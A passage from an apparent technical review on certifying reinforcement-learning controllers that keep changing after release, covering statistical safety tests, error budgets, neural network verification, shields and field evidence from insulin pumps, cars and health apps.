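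$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The probability is over possible data sets, so with $\delta$ at 5%, at most one data set in 20 would lead to the release of an unacceptable policy. The formula does not guarantee that a released policy harms the patient at most 5% of the time.

They tried this on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal trials. Two settings determined the insulin dose before each meal, and a random pair was drawn each day from a range that a physician might specify. The algorithm considered 27 narrower ranges and required 95% confidence that a new range would not make low glucose more common. Because one pair of settings applied for the whole day, each day's weight was a single ratio, which avoided the huge products above.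 With so few candidates, the algorithm tested them all on the same data and divided the allowed 5% chance of error among the tests.

In the experiment's 200 trials, the algorithm made its first changes after about one month of data and had found one in every trial by about five months. It never made low glucose more prevalent, while a similar algorithm without the test often did when data were scarce. With no failures in 200 trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 1.5%, so the algorithm met its 5% limit in this simulator. However, it relied on the t-test, so the result is experimental evidence and not a strict guarantee.

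The time spent with high glucose often increased, because the constraint covered only low glucose. When the researchers constrained high glucose instead, the algorithm stayed within that limit. The test also compared each new range with the initial one, which included settings that caused frequent low glucose. The more dangerous the initial range, the easier the test is to pass, so a certifier should also ask for an absolute limit.

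The data came from exploration. Thomas and colleagues note that if the patient had used the same pair of settings every day, the algorithm could not have evaluated any other pair. Only the physician's range limited this exploration.

### Actions the old policy never took

Suppose a new policy would give 8 units on one morning in five, a dose the old policy never gave. Glucose would be low for 30% of the day after that dose and for 2% on other days, for a true average of 7.6%. But the records include no mornings with the 8-unit dose, so the weighted estimate leaves out its effect and comes out at 1.6%. The new policy would appear well within a 4% limit. For a policy that gave 8 units every morning, the estimated time with low glucose would be zero.

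According to the 2015 paper, importance weighting underestimates the result in such cases. Underestimating a reward is cautious, because the test requires a minimum, but underestimating a cost makes a dangerous policy look harmless. The manufacturer can correct this by measuring the share of the day without low glucose and requiring at least 96%. In the example, the estimate would be 78.4%, and the policy would fail.

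The 2019 algorithm avoids the problem by considering only settings that were possible under the old policy, so the learner can change how often it uses known doses but cannot introduce a new one. Evidence about new doses must come from a simulator, a clinical trial or other patients.

An action that the old policy took very rarely can cause the same error. If the pump gave the 8-unit dose at random on one in 1,000 mornings, a year of records has about a 70% chance of containing no example. A certifier should therefore check both whether the old policy could have taken each action that the new one would use and how many times it did.

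### Showing that a rare event is rare enough

If an event happens at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, a manufacturer needs enough event-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$T=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For a limit of one fatal accident per million hours, roughly the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave, $T$ is about 3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving 10 hours a day would take 300 days to reach that total. In one week it drives 70,000 hours, and if none of them includes a fatal accident, that shows only that the rate is below 43 per million hours. Road driving therefore cannot show that a weekly update meets the limit before the next one is due.

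Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made this argument well known for driving. They calculated that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

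*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes estimates of this kind, including RAND's, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock calculated it with an exact formula for zero failures.

A car that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without an event.

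Testing is much faster for common events. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough. The fleet of 1,000 vehicles could cover this in just over six days at 25 miles per hour. But a car would need to be about ten times safer than a human driver to have a 74% chance of driving those miles without a crash. Fewer minor crashes also do not prove there will be fewer deaths, because an update might prevent scrapes in car parks but worsen high-speed braking.

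Even for crashes, a comparison with human drivers requires miles driven in the same range and frequency of conditions that humans face, as Martyn Thomas (2016) points out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers. A million miles on dry motorways would provide little evidence about icy streets.

### Repeated tests

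A test with a 5% chance of passing an unsafe update is much less reassuring when the manufacturer uses it every week. If all 52 updates in a year were unsafe and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 93\%.$$

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) originally stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. With $\delta$ at 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. Thomas left open whether the tighter formula $1-(1-\delta)^k$ also holds, because the rounds share training data and are not independent.

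The manufacturer can instead share a total error budget of 5% among the 52 tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each. The event-free driving needed for each update then rises from 3 million hours to

$$\frac{\ln(52/0.05)}{10^{-6}}\approx 7\ \text{million hours},$$

or almost two years for the fleet. For the pump's limit of one severe low per 1,000 days, the same shared budget raises the requirement from 3,000 patient-days to about 7,000.

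The budget has to cover every test, including those that an update fails. Otherwise a manufacturer could make small changes to a rejected update and keep resubmitting it until it passed by chance.

#### A series of updates with no fixed end

Dividing the budget equally does not work if nobody knows how many updates there will be. The manufacturer can instead give test number $k$ a share of

$$\delta_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

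These shares add up to no more than 5%, however long the series continues. The first test gets 2.5% and needs 3.7 million event-free hours. The 52nd needs 10.9 million, and the 520th, after ten years of weekly updates, needs 15.5 million. The requirement grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the test's share.

#### Tests that may stop at any time

Suppose a fatal accident happens during the planned 3 million hours. The manufacturer extends the test to 4.7 million hours, the length required if the test had been planned to allow one accident. If no further accident occurs, the manufacturer declares success. A car exactly at the limit now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it has two opportunities to pass. If the manufacturer could keep extending the test without limit, the car would eventually pass.

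A test can allow for this by keeping a running score. If $T$ is the exposure in millions of hours and $N$ is the number of events so far, one suitable score is

$$M=10^{-N}\,e^{0.9T}.$$

The score starts at 1, grows while no events occur, and falls by a factor of ten at each event. The manufacturer may release the update once the score reaches 20. If the car's true event rate is at or above the limit of one per million hours, the score does not grow on average and, by Ville's inequality, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The manufacturer can therefore check the results every day and decide whether to stop or continue the test without raising this chance above 5%.

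This flexibility requires some extra exposure. Without an event, the score reaches 20 after 3.3 million hours instead of 3.0 million, and with one event it takes 5.9 million instead of 4.7 million. To combine this test with a budget for an endless series of updates, the manufacturer would replace 20 with $1/\delta_k$.

### Proving a changed neural network safe

A proof about an update does not use up any of the error budget. For a neural network, the claim to be proved usually covers all inputs in a stated region. For example, the manufacturer might claim that whenever glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the network's commanded insulin rate is at most 0.5 units an hour. Verification software passes the whole region through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's output. If the final upper bound is at most 0.5, the claim holds throughout the region.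 If it is higher, the bounds may just be too loose, so the software splits the region into smaller parts and recomputes the bounds for each.

To prove that a system stays safe over time, the software also needs a model of the car or patient. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) verified neural controllers for adaptive cruise control and two other simulated tasks. At each step, his software encloses all reachable states in simple geometric shapes. If the shapes for a new step lie inside those already checked, no new states can appear, and the proof covers unlimited time. Bacci allowed 300 seconds for each controller. He also computed the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state for policies that choose actions at random, which matters for a controller that explores.

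In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi (2023) uses verification to choose among trained networks before deployment. Training may only encourage a network to follow a rule, but a network that breaks a strict requirement fails the check afterwards. His software, ProVe, also estimates the probability of a violation. If such an estimate weights all inputs equally, it can differ greatly from how often violations occur on the road, where some inputs are far more common.

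After an update, the engineer can often reuse part of the old proof. If training changed only the last layers, the bounds for the earlier layers are still valid. If all the layers changed slightly, the software can bound the difference between the old and new networks. Suppose the old proof showed a maximum rate of 0.3 units an hour in the low-glucose region. If the outputs of the two networks differ by at most 0.1 there, the new maximum is at most 0.4 and the claim still holds. If the bound on the difference were 0.3, the new maximum could be 0.6, and the software would have to analyse the new network directly.

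When a proof covers behavior over time, the most useful part to keep is the old controller's invariant set. Finding such a set can take a long search, but checking it against a new network only requires looking one time step ahead. From every state in the set, the new network's action must lead to a state that is also in the set. If the check fails, the network may still be safe with a different set. The engineer cannot reuse any of the old proof if the update changes the meaning of an input, for instance by filtering the glucose readings differently.

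Network size and computing time both limit such proofs. In reviewing verification tools, Bacci treats networks with thousands of units as large. A dosing policy with a few inputs can be smaller than that, while networks that process camera images are usually much larger. A check that takes 300 seconds fits easily into a weekly release, but if a pump changed its network at every five-minute decision, each proof would have to finish before the next decision. A fixed shield after the network avoids this, because the shield's proof does not depend on the network.

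### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new version receives the same inputs as the old one and the software logs the new version's commands. Only the old version controls the machine, so the test exposes nobody to the new one. Testers can find software faults, measure how often the two versions disagree and check limits on the commands themselves, such as whether the shadow version of the pump ever commands more than 3 units an hour.

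Shadow running does not show what would have happened if the new version had controlled the machine. As with importance weighting, the records contain no outcomes for actions the machine never took. Suppose the new version would have braked a second later than the old one. The old version brakes, the gap stays safe, and from then on the new version receives inputs from a situation it would not have created.

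In a staged release, the manufacturer gives the update to a few users first and expands the group if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an update causes 100 fatal accidents per million hours, a hundred times the limit. In one week, the full fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have about seven fatal accidents. A first group of ten vehicles would average 0.07, so starting small prevents most of the harm. However, there is a 93% chance that the group would have no fatal accident that week and the manufacturer would expand the release. A small first stage can reveal a fault that shows up every few hundred hours, but it provides very little evidence about rare events.

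The first group should also be a random sample. If the manufacturer starts with volunteers in one sunny city, the early results may not apply elsewhere. Staging also takes time. If the manufacturer released a new version every week, a version that needed three weekly stages would be out of date before it reached everyone.

### Using evidence from an earlier version

Over a year of weekly versions, the fleet drives 3.64 million hours. If no fatal accident occurs, the manufacturer can show with 95% confidence that the average fatal accident rate across those versions was below about 0.8 per million hours. But the latest version drove only 70,000 of those hours, so its rate could be 43 times the limit and still be consistent with having no fatal accidents. The certifier can therefore use the pooled record to assess the manufacturer's past updates, but not to establish that the current one meets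 the limit.

Evidence carries over better when the manufacturer can show how little has changed. Suppose each trip lasts an hour and the old version has driven 6 million hours without a fatal accident, which puts its rate below 0.5 per million hours. Shadow running shows that the old and new versions disagree on one trip in 1,000. On every other trip they behave identically, so the old record applies. If $p$ is the chance of a fatal accident on a trip where they disagree, the new version's rate per hour is at most

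$$0.5\times10^{-6}+0.001\,p .$$

To stay within one per million, $p$ must be at most 1 in 2,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 trips on which the versions disagree, all without a fatal accident. (Since the old version's rate is also a 95% claim, the combined confidence is at least 90%.)

Collecting 6,000 such trips on the road would take 6 million hours, so the manufacturer saves time only if it recreates the disagreements found in shadow running. It could run 6,000 tests on a closed track or in a simulator in about a week. These tests can stand in for road trips only if the recreated situations are a fair sample of the real ones and the car responds as it would on the road.

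## Experiments in simulators and on laboratory hardware

In a simulator, researchers can let a policy change freely and count every violation, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. The results show whether a limit holds in working software, which always approximates the version in the proof. They are weaker evidence that the limit will hold on a road or with a patient, because a simulator contains only what its designers put in.

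### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) tested SOOPER, a method that starts from a baseline policy. At each step, the software adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes its proposed action and the baseline policy controls the system from then on. If the sum is below the limit, the software allows the learner's action. Otherwise, the baseline policy acts.

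Suppose a patient on an insulin pump is permitted 58 minutes of low glucose a day and has had 20 by noon. Giving the proposed dose and then following the usual dosing rule would add at most 30 minutes. The total would be at most 50, which is within the limit, so the pump gives the dose. If the patient had already had 35 minutes, the total could reach 65, so the pump would follow the usual rule instead.

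Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a stated confidence, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. The proof assumes that the baseline policy respects the limit under every model consistent with the initial data, that the system responds smoothly, and that the software estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The pessimism comes from a surcharge on each step's cost, equal to the model's uncertainty multiplied by

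$$\lambda = C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $C$ is at least the largest cost of one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $d$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence band and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. With $C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $d=4$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the cost of a step that can cost at most 1, and the learner would hardly ever act.

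The software estimates uncertainty from how much an ensemble of neural networks disagree, which does not guarantee accuracy. In one experiment, the researchers also varied the surcharge like any other setting. Raising it kept the cost within the limit more reliably but reduced the reward. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the software they tested, and the experimental results have to be judged without it.

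To imitate moving from a simulator to a real machine, the researchers trained the baseline policy in a simulator with altered physics and then let SOOPER learn in the unaltered one. The five tasks used a simulated race car and two benchmark collections, RWRL and Safety Gym. In the Safety Gym tasks, a robot drives to a goal, and the cost rises whenever it hits an obstacle or enters a hazard zone. The limit applied to the average total cost of an episode.

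The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also falls back on a backup policy, and with two ordinary constrained learners, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which have no guarantee of staying within the limit during learning. Every method started from the same baseline policy and ran five times. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and its final reward was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within it.

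Wendl and colleagues report the largest cost measured at any point in learning, which is more useful to a certifier than the cost of the final policy, but each measurement is an average over 128 episodes. With a limit of 25, for example, 127 episodes costing 20 each and one costing 600 would average 24.5 and count as safe. The measurements are therefore a fair test of a limit on average cost, but they cannot show that every episode stayed within the limit.

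In a further test, SOOPER kept to the limit on every task even though one of the proof's assumptions failed. The proof assumes bell-shaped noise added to the system's motion, but the researchers disturbed the commands, by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. They had trained the baseline policy without this disturbance, but it was cautious enough to absorb the error. A certifier should therefore check how large the baseline's margin is as well as whether each assumption is exactly true.

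SOOPER also makes the learner less dependent on the baseline policy that protects it. The learner practises in the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the baseline would have taken over, and the learner receives only the reward the baseline would have earned from there. The learner therefore gains by finding safe actions that earn more than the baseline would. When the researchers removed this rule, costs stayed high on the two tasks they examined.

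### A policy that changed on a real race car

Wendl and colleagues also let the policy learn on a real remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the motion-capture system that measured its position. The baseline policy came from a physics simulator, and the software retrained the policy on data from the real car as it drove. Over five runs, the reward roughly doubled and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. The cost also stayed within the limit in five more runs that used a baseline policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving.

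This is stronger evidence than any simulation, because the test used real delays and friction instead of a model of them that could be wrong. But there were only five runs. Even if none had a violation, we could be 95% confident only that the chance of a violation in a run was below 45%. The published curves show the mean and standard error of the five runs, so one run could have exceeded the limit while the mean stayed below it.

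The car could hit a tyre and still stay within the limit. The task's cost function scores a collision as the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so hitting a tyre at half the speed adds a quarter as much. This is a sensible way to score damage to a toy car, but for collisions with pedestrians, a certifier would want a separate limit on any contact.

The car also returned to a starting position after each attempt. The pump needs to learn without such resets and under limits on the probability of reaching particular states, and Wendl and colleagues name both as open problems.

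### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

A limit on every step is a harder test. Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways for a shield to enforce one. Suppose the car's learner asks to speed up when only braking at 2 m/s² or more is safe:

- Replacement discards the request and substitutes a random safe action or the backup controller's action, such as full braking.
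- Projection substitutes the nearest safe action, which is braking at exactly 2 m/s².
- Masking works like the preemptive shield described earlier, offering the learner only safe actions.

The tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. At every step of both tasks, the system had to stay inside an invariant set that the researchers had computed in advance. They combined each kind of shield with five learners, ran each combination ten times, and trained for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone.

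No shielded learner left the safe set during training, while the unshielded ones did even after their performance had levelled off. On the drone, each combination had ten runs of 200,000 steps, or 2 million steps in total. If the steps were independent, zero violations in 2 million steps would put the true violation rate below 1.5 per million steps with 95% confidence.

The shields often improved the reward as well. After training, the researchers tested the policies on the drone for 30 episodes. The table gives the results for three of the learners. Rewards closer to zero are better. PPO and TD3 are standard learning algorithms, and the discrete version of PPO chooses from a short list of commands.

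| Learner | Violation rate without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with random replacement | Reward with projection | Reward with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

For two of these learners, the task was so hard without a shield that adding one did not reduce their reward. Discrete PPO solved the task without a shield, and projection and masking both lowered its reward. Averaged over all five learners, replacement gave the highest reward. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that shielding always reduces reward by the same amount, since the effect depends on the learner and on how the shield corrects it.

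The experiments also compared ways to train a learner whose actions the shield changes. With continuous PPO and random replacement, the shield replaced 23% of actions after training if the learner received no penalty for unsafe proposals, and 10% if it did. If the software instead recorded the replacement as though the learner had chosen it, the shield replaced 86%. All three versions had zero violations, but the third would be far more dangerous if the shield failed. A certifier should therefore ask for the replacement rate as well as the number of violations.

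Zero violations was the expected result because the simulator satisfied the proof's assumptions. The researchers drew the disturbances from the same bounded range they had used to compute the safe set, and the shield received the true state. The experiment is good evidence that the software implements the proof correctly, but it cannot show what happens when a gust of wind exceeds that range.

Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Even under these conditions, small rounding errors sometimes left that problem with no solution, so the researchers needed a fallback. Projection also puts the system at the edge of what is safe, which can leave very few safe actions at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable controller to build it from. Their proof uses exact arithmetic, so a certifier should ask how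 the manufacturer allows for rounding in the device.

### A shield with learned models

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents X-MPSC, a method that does not need a known model of the system. It trains five small neural networks to predict the system's motion, starting from 8,000 steps recorded under a safe but clumsy controller. At 50 steps a second, that is less than three minutes of data.

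Before each action, the software plans several steps ahead. Each network surrounds its predicted path with a tube that allows for error. All five tubes must stay within the limits and end in a region from which the system can recover. The software then applies the safe action closest to the learner's proposal. If it finds no safe plan, it continues with the previous one.

The tasks were a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, a two-jointed arm and a drone. Each had limits on state variables, such as the pole's angle, that applied at every step. Gronauer and colleagues counted all violations during training, averaged the counts over five runs, and compared X-MPSC with five other learners, including Constrained Policy Optimization.

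X-MPSC still had some violations, but far fewer than the other methods on most tasks, though one of them did about as well on the drone. When the researchers added a rough physics model whose parameters were wrong by 20%, X-MPSC's violations fell by about a factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and almost zero on the drone. Without this model, its final reward was slightly below that of the highest-scoring competing method on the cart and drone tasks, and further below it on the other two.

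The safety argument for X-MPSC depends on the tubes containing the system's real path. Gronauer and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, because a learned model is accurate only where it has data. In the cart and pole task, the pole starts upright, where even a small push makes it fall, so the learner quickly reaches states on which the networks have not been trained. The violations early in training with the Gaussian process shields described earlier had a similar cause.

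The software departs from the argument in two other ways. It estimates the recoverable region by drawing a boundary around all the states in which it has found a plan, so the region can include states that the system has never visited and cannot recover from. It also sometimes fails to find a plan. This usually happened on at most 2% of steps, but on the arm the worst case was about 39%. After several failures in a row, the software turns the limits into penalties, so it may then choose an action that is predicted to break them. A certifier should ask for a log of the steps on which this happens, because the device has no hard limit during them.

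The total number of violations also depends on how long each method trains. Gronauer and colleagues paired X-MPSC with a learner that needs relatively little data, which reduces the opportunities for a violation. Reporting violations per thousand steps alongside the total would separate safer behaviour from shorter training. Each episode also ended at the first violation, so the totals don't show how much harm would have followed.

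### Simulated traffic and simulated patients

Cars and patients are harder to simulate than pendulums. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers 47 papers on methods of this kind, of which 18 concern driving and none concerns a medical device. Only two of the driving papers include experiments on a physical vehicle.

The driving studies mostly agree with the results on simpler tasks. In one car-following study described in the survey, a learner with a safety filter learned faster than one without. In another, on adaptive cruise control, the learner learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In a third, a learner reached its goal less often with masking than with projection, possibly because the masked learner had only three actions to choose from. If those were braking at 6 m/s², holding speed and accelerating at 2 m/s², a filter that required braking of at least 2 m/s²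 would leave only emergency braking at 6 m/s².

In her doctoral thesis, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) reports that shielded learners for cars and ships followed their safety rules during both training and use. They typically learned at least as fast as learners that received the rules only through the reward. Her hardware tests showed that the calculations ran fast enough for a real machine. She points out that engineers can usually obtain a good model of their own vehicle, but that other road users are much less predictable.

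Cars replayed from recorded traffic move as real ones did, but they do not react to the learner's car. Suppose a recorded car follows 15 m behind the learner's car at 20 m/s. If the learner slows to 15 m/s, the recorded car drives into it three seconds later, although a real driver would have braked. The violation count then includes crashes that would not have happened. It can also miss crashes that a real driver might have caused by panicking when the learner did something strange. Simulated drivers react, but only in ways the designer's model of a driver allows. A manufacturer that uses both kinds of test can at least check whether a result depends on which kind is used.

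The 200 simulated insulin trials of the 2019 Seldonian algorithm all used the same simulated adult, so they provide no evidence about patients who respond differently. To provide it, the researchers would have to repeat the trials on many simulated patients and report each patient's results separately. They would also need to report time in range alongside time with low glucose.

### Averages, tuning and drift

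An average over repeated runs can hide a dangerous run, just as an average over patients can hide the few in danger. In a published graph, one bad run out of 20 would appear only as a wider band around the mean. Researchers should publish the worst run as well as the mean.

Tuning also makes results look better. Gronauer and colleagues searched for good settings for every method and reported only the best. They adjusted X-MPSC's planning horizon, and the speed at which its recoverable region grows, separately for each task. To study the effect of such settings on the pendulum, they tried 54 combinations with five training runs each, 270 in total. Comparing methods at their best is fair, but it leaves out the violations a developer would cause while tuning. On a real patient, each of these runs would itself be exploration. A manufacturer can avoid tuning on patients by fixing all the settings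 in a simulator. The certifier should then see results for those settings on simulated patients not used for tuning.

SOOPER's test of a changed simulator has a similar weakness. The two simulators differed in a few physical parameters that the researchers chose, such as the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. They also trained the baseline policy on a range of such parameters to make it cautious. A manufacturer could likewise train a policy on a range of insulin sensitivities, but varying these parameters would not produce a blocked tube or a forgotten meal.

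None of these experiments deliberately changed the machine while it was learning, and most were short. In the pendulum study of X-MPSC's settings, training lasted 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes at 50 steps a second, which is too short for brakes to wear noticeably or for a patient to lose weight. The experiments therefore cannot show how well the methods work under drift, which is a main reason for letting a system keep learning after release.

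Researchers could easily add drift to a simulator. Partway through a run, they could reduce the car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², or gradually increase the drop in blood glucose from one unit of insulin from 40 to 60 mg/dL, without signaling the change to the software. They would then count violations both before the software detected the change and after it switched to its backup controller. An outside evaluator should choose the size and timing of the change, because a manufacturer who knew them could tune the software to pass.

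## Observed use in patients, vehicles and buildings

Outside the laboratory, drift occurs on its own. Patients' insulin needs change, people tire of messages on their phones, and temperature sensors go out of calibration. An insulin pump, two health apps, several cooling plants and a small electric car have all learned under such conditions in real use. Their records are short and incomplete, but they include faults that no simulator designer had included.

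### An insulin pump that adapts to its user

The iLet bionic pancreas, made by the US company Beta Bionics, closely resembles the pump in the running example. In May 2023 the FDA (2023) cleared its dosing software for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. To set it up, the user enters only a body weight. Every five minutes, the software reads a glucose sensor and runs three algorithms in parallel. One sets the background insulin, one adds corrections, and one doses for meals, which the user announces as usual-sized, larger or smaller. All three keep adapting for as long as the person wears the device, so the iLet is a continuously learning system.

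The FDA summary describes the iLet's method as adaptive control and doesn't mention giving doses partly to learn their effect. The iLet therefore provides evidence about a policy that keeps changing while in use on a patient, but not about exploration.

Some limits stay fixed while the algorithms adapt:

- Background insulin cannot exceed 11.5 units an hour.
- An automatic correction cannot exceed 3 units, or 6 if the sensor is offline and the user enters a fingerstick reading.
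- A meal dose cannot exceed 24 units.

An auditor could check these limits from a delivery log, but they are loose. If one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, as in the running example, a single 3-unit correction lowers it by 120 mg/dL. Repeating that correction at every five-minute decision would total 36 units an hour. The iLet may well have other limits that prevent this, but the summary gives no cap on active insulin or the hourly total, so an outsider cannot check them.

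Beta Bionics' main evidence was a 13-week randomised trial that compared the iLet with usual care in 440 participants at 16 US sites. Two people in the iLet group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. In both cases, the infusion set that carries insulin under the skin had failed. A maximum dose does not protect against this. A blocked tube could also distort what the software learns, because doses that never reach the patient appear to have no effect. If the software then raised its estimate of how much insulin the patient needed, its doses could be too high once the patient replaced the tube. A certifier should ask how the software detects such data and excludes them from learning.

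*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* reviews four 13-week studies. It reports that HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the previous few months, fell by about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, with minimal increases in low glucose or adverse events. The smallest study had 90 participants, the same number as an extension of the 440-person trial. The four studies may therefore share patients, and a certifier should check for overlap before counting them as independent tests.

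A Dutch conference report, *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, summarises that extension. After 13 weeks of usual care, 90 people switched to the iLet for another 13 weeks. One adult had two episodes of severe hypoglycaemia on the iLet and had also had two on usual care. One child developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed.

Two severe lows in 8,190 patient-days (90 people for 91 days) is a rate of about one in 4,100 days. Even the upper 95% confidence bound, about one in 1,300, is within the illustrative limit of one in 1,000. But one person had both lows, which makes the bound's assumption that they were independent doubtful. That person's own rate was one in 45 days, about 22 times the limit. There is no sign that the iLet made this patient worse, but checking only the average rate would have missed the patient who most needed attention.

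There were too few cases of ketoacidosis to show whether the iLet raises the risk. About 333 people used the iLet in the main trial, and two cases occurred in roughly 30,000 patient-days. None of the 90 people had ketoacidosis during usual care, but even at the iLet group's rate, a group of that size would have a 58% chance of going 13 weeks without a case.

Data on larger numbers of patients have to come from ordinary use. When the review *Closed-loop therapy* appeared, nobody had published an analysis of ordinary use for the iLet. For another adaptive pump, the Medtronic 780G, the review cites records from more than 100,000 people, who on average spent 72% of their time in range and 2% below it. Chance cannot explain an average based on so many people, but a certifier would also need the distribution across patients, because a few could be in danger even when the average is good.

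The software may also change between records. The FDA (2023) cleared the iLet's dosing software a second time in September 2023, four months after the first clearance, so records pooled from before and after that date may mix two releases.

### Health apps that explore

Two trials of health apps went further by using software designed to explore. A badly timed message may annoy people or lead them to ignore later messages, but it is much less dangerous than a wrong dose of insulin, so the researchers could let the software experiment on every participant.

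HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages physical activity. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of the learning algorithm for the app's second version. A 90-day trial tested this version on people with mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. It learns a separate policy for each person and updates it every night.

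The method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over the benefit of a message in each situation. The probability that it sends the message equals the probability that the benefit outweighs the estimated harm of tiring the user. Its choices are quite random when there is little data and become less random as data accumulate.

HeartSteps has one fixed safety rule, which stops it from sending anything if the sensors suggest that the person may be driving. Like a fixed shield, this rule stays the same after every nightly update, but its reliability depends on the sensors.

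The algorithm also keeps the probability of sending a message away from 0 and 1. This forces it to keep exploring, which gives researchers the records of both choices that they need for off-policy evaluation after the trial. If the lowest permitted probability were 20%, with five decisions a day for 90 days, the app would send about 90 messages even to someone whose data clearly showed that they did not help. That is acceptable for suggestions to take a walk, but it would be dangerous for a pump to have to keep trying every dose on its list.

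An earlier HeartSteps study followed 37 adults for 42 days and found that the effect of suggestions weakened over time. Liao and colleagues therefore added a running measure of recent messages to the state. At each decision time, the software multiplies the measure by 0.95 and adds one if it has sent a message since the last decision. The weight of a message halves after about 13.5 decisions, or nearly three days. This accounts for a kind of drift the researchers had already observed, but not for changes they hadn't foreseen, such as an injury that stops someone walking.

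### Faults found by monitoring

The other app, Oralytics, encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 participants that ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each participant had an electric toothbrush with sensors, and the software decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send a message.

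Every Sunday, the software used all participants' data to update a single shared policy. In simulations built from the trial's data, this approach gave an average brushing score of 69.7, against 69.4 when each person had a separate policy. Sharing the data did not lower the average score in these simulations, but insulin may be different, because a dose that suits the average patient can harm an unusual one.

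Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain how the team watched the system. They set a minimum and a maximum number of messages, and staff checked each participant's count every day. The software emailed the engineers when it detected a serious fault, and it had a prepared response for each kind. The trial's fault table has 15 entries, grouped here by type:

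| Fault | Entries | Participants affected per entry | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | Phones kept using their last schedule |
| The software could not read its database | 3 | 1 to 5 | Each message had a 50% chance of being sent |
| Data on app use did not arrive | 8 | 1 | The software stored the record but did not learn from it |

These responses kept the trial running without improvised changes to the algorithm. Only the third would also suit a pump, since a device should not learn from faulty data. A phone can safely follow a schedule of messages made days ago, but a pump cannot safely follow an old schedule of doses without checking the patient's current glucose. Choosing doses at random would be even worse, because it replaces a failed policy with pure exploration. A pump whose policy fails needs a verified backup controller instead.

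The table also has five entries dated November or December 2024, months after the trial ended, so the year is presumably wrong. Wrong dates do little harm in a trial of toothbrushing messages, but an auditor of a pump would need correct dates to match each fault to the policy running that day.

The automatic checks missed a fault that clinical staff noticed when their dashboard showed that only a small fraction of participants had any messages scheduled. The learning service was working properly, but another component had timed out before receiving its response and had sent blank schedules to the phones. Engineers fixed the fault on the next working day. A similar fault in a pump could leave a patient without insulin even if the dosing algorithm passed every check.

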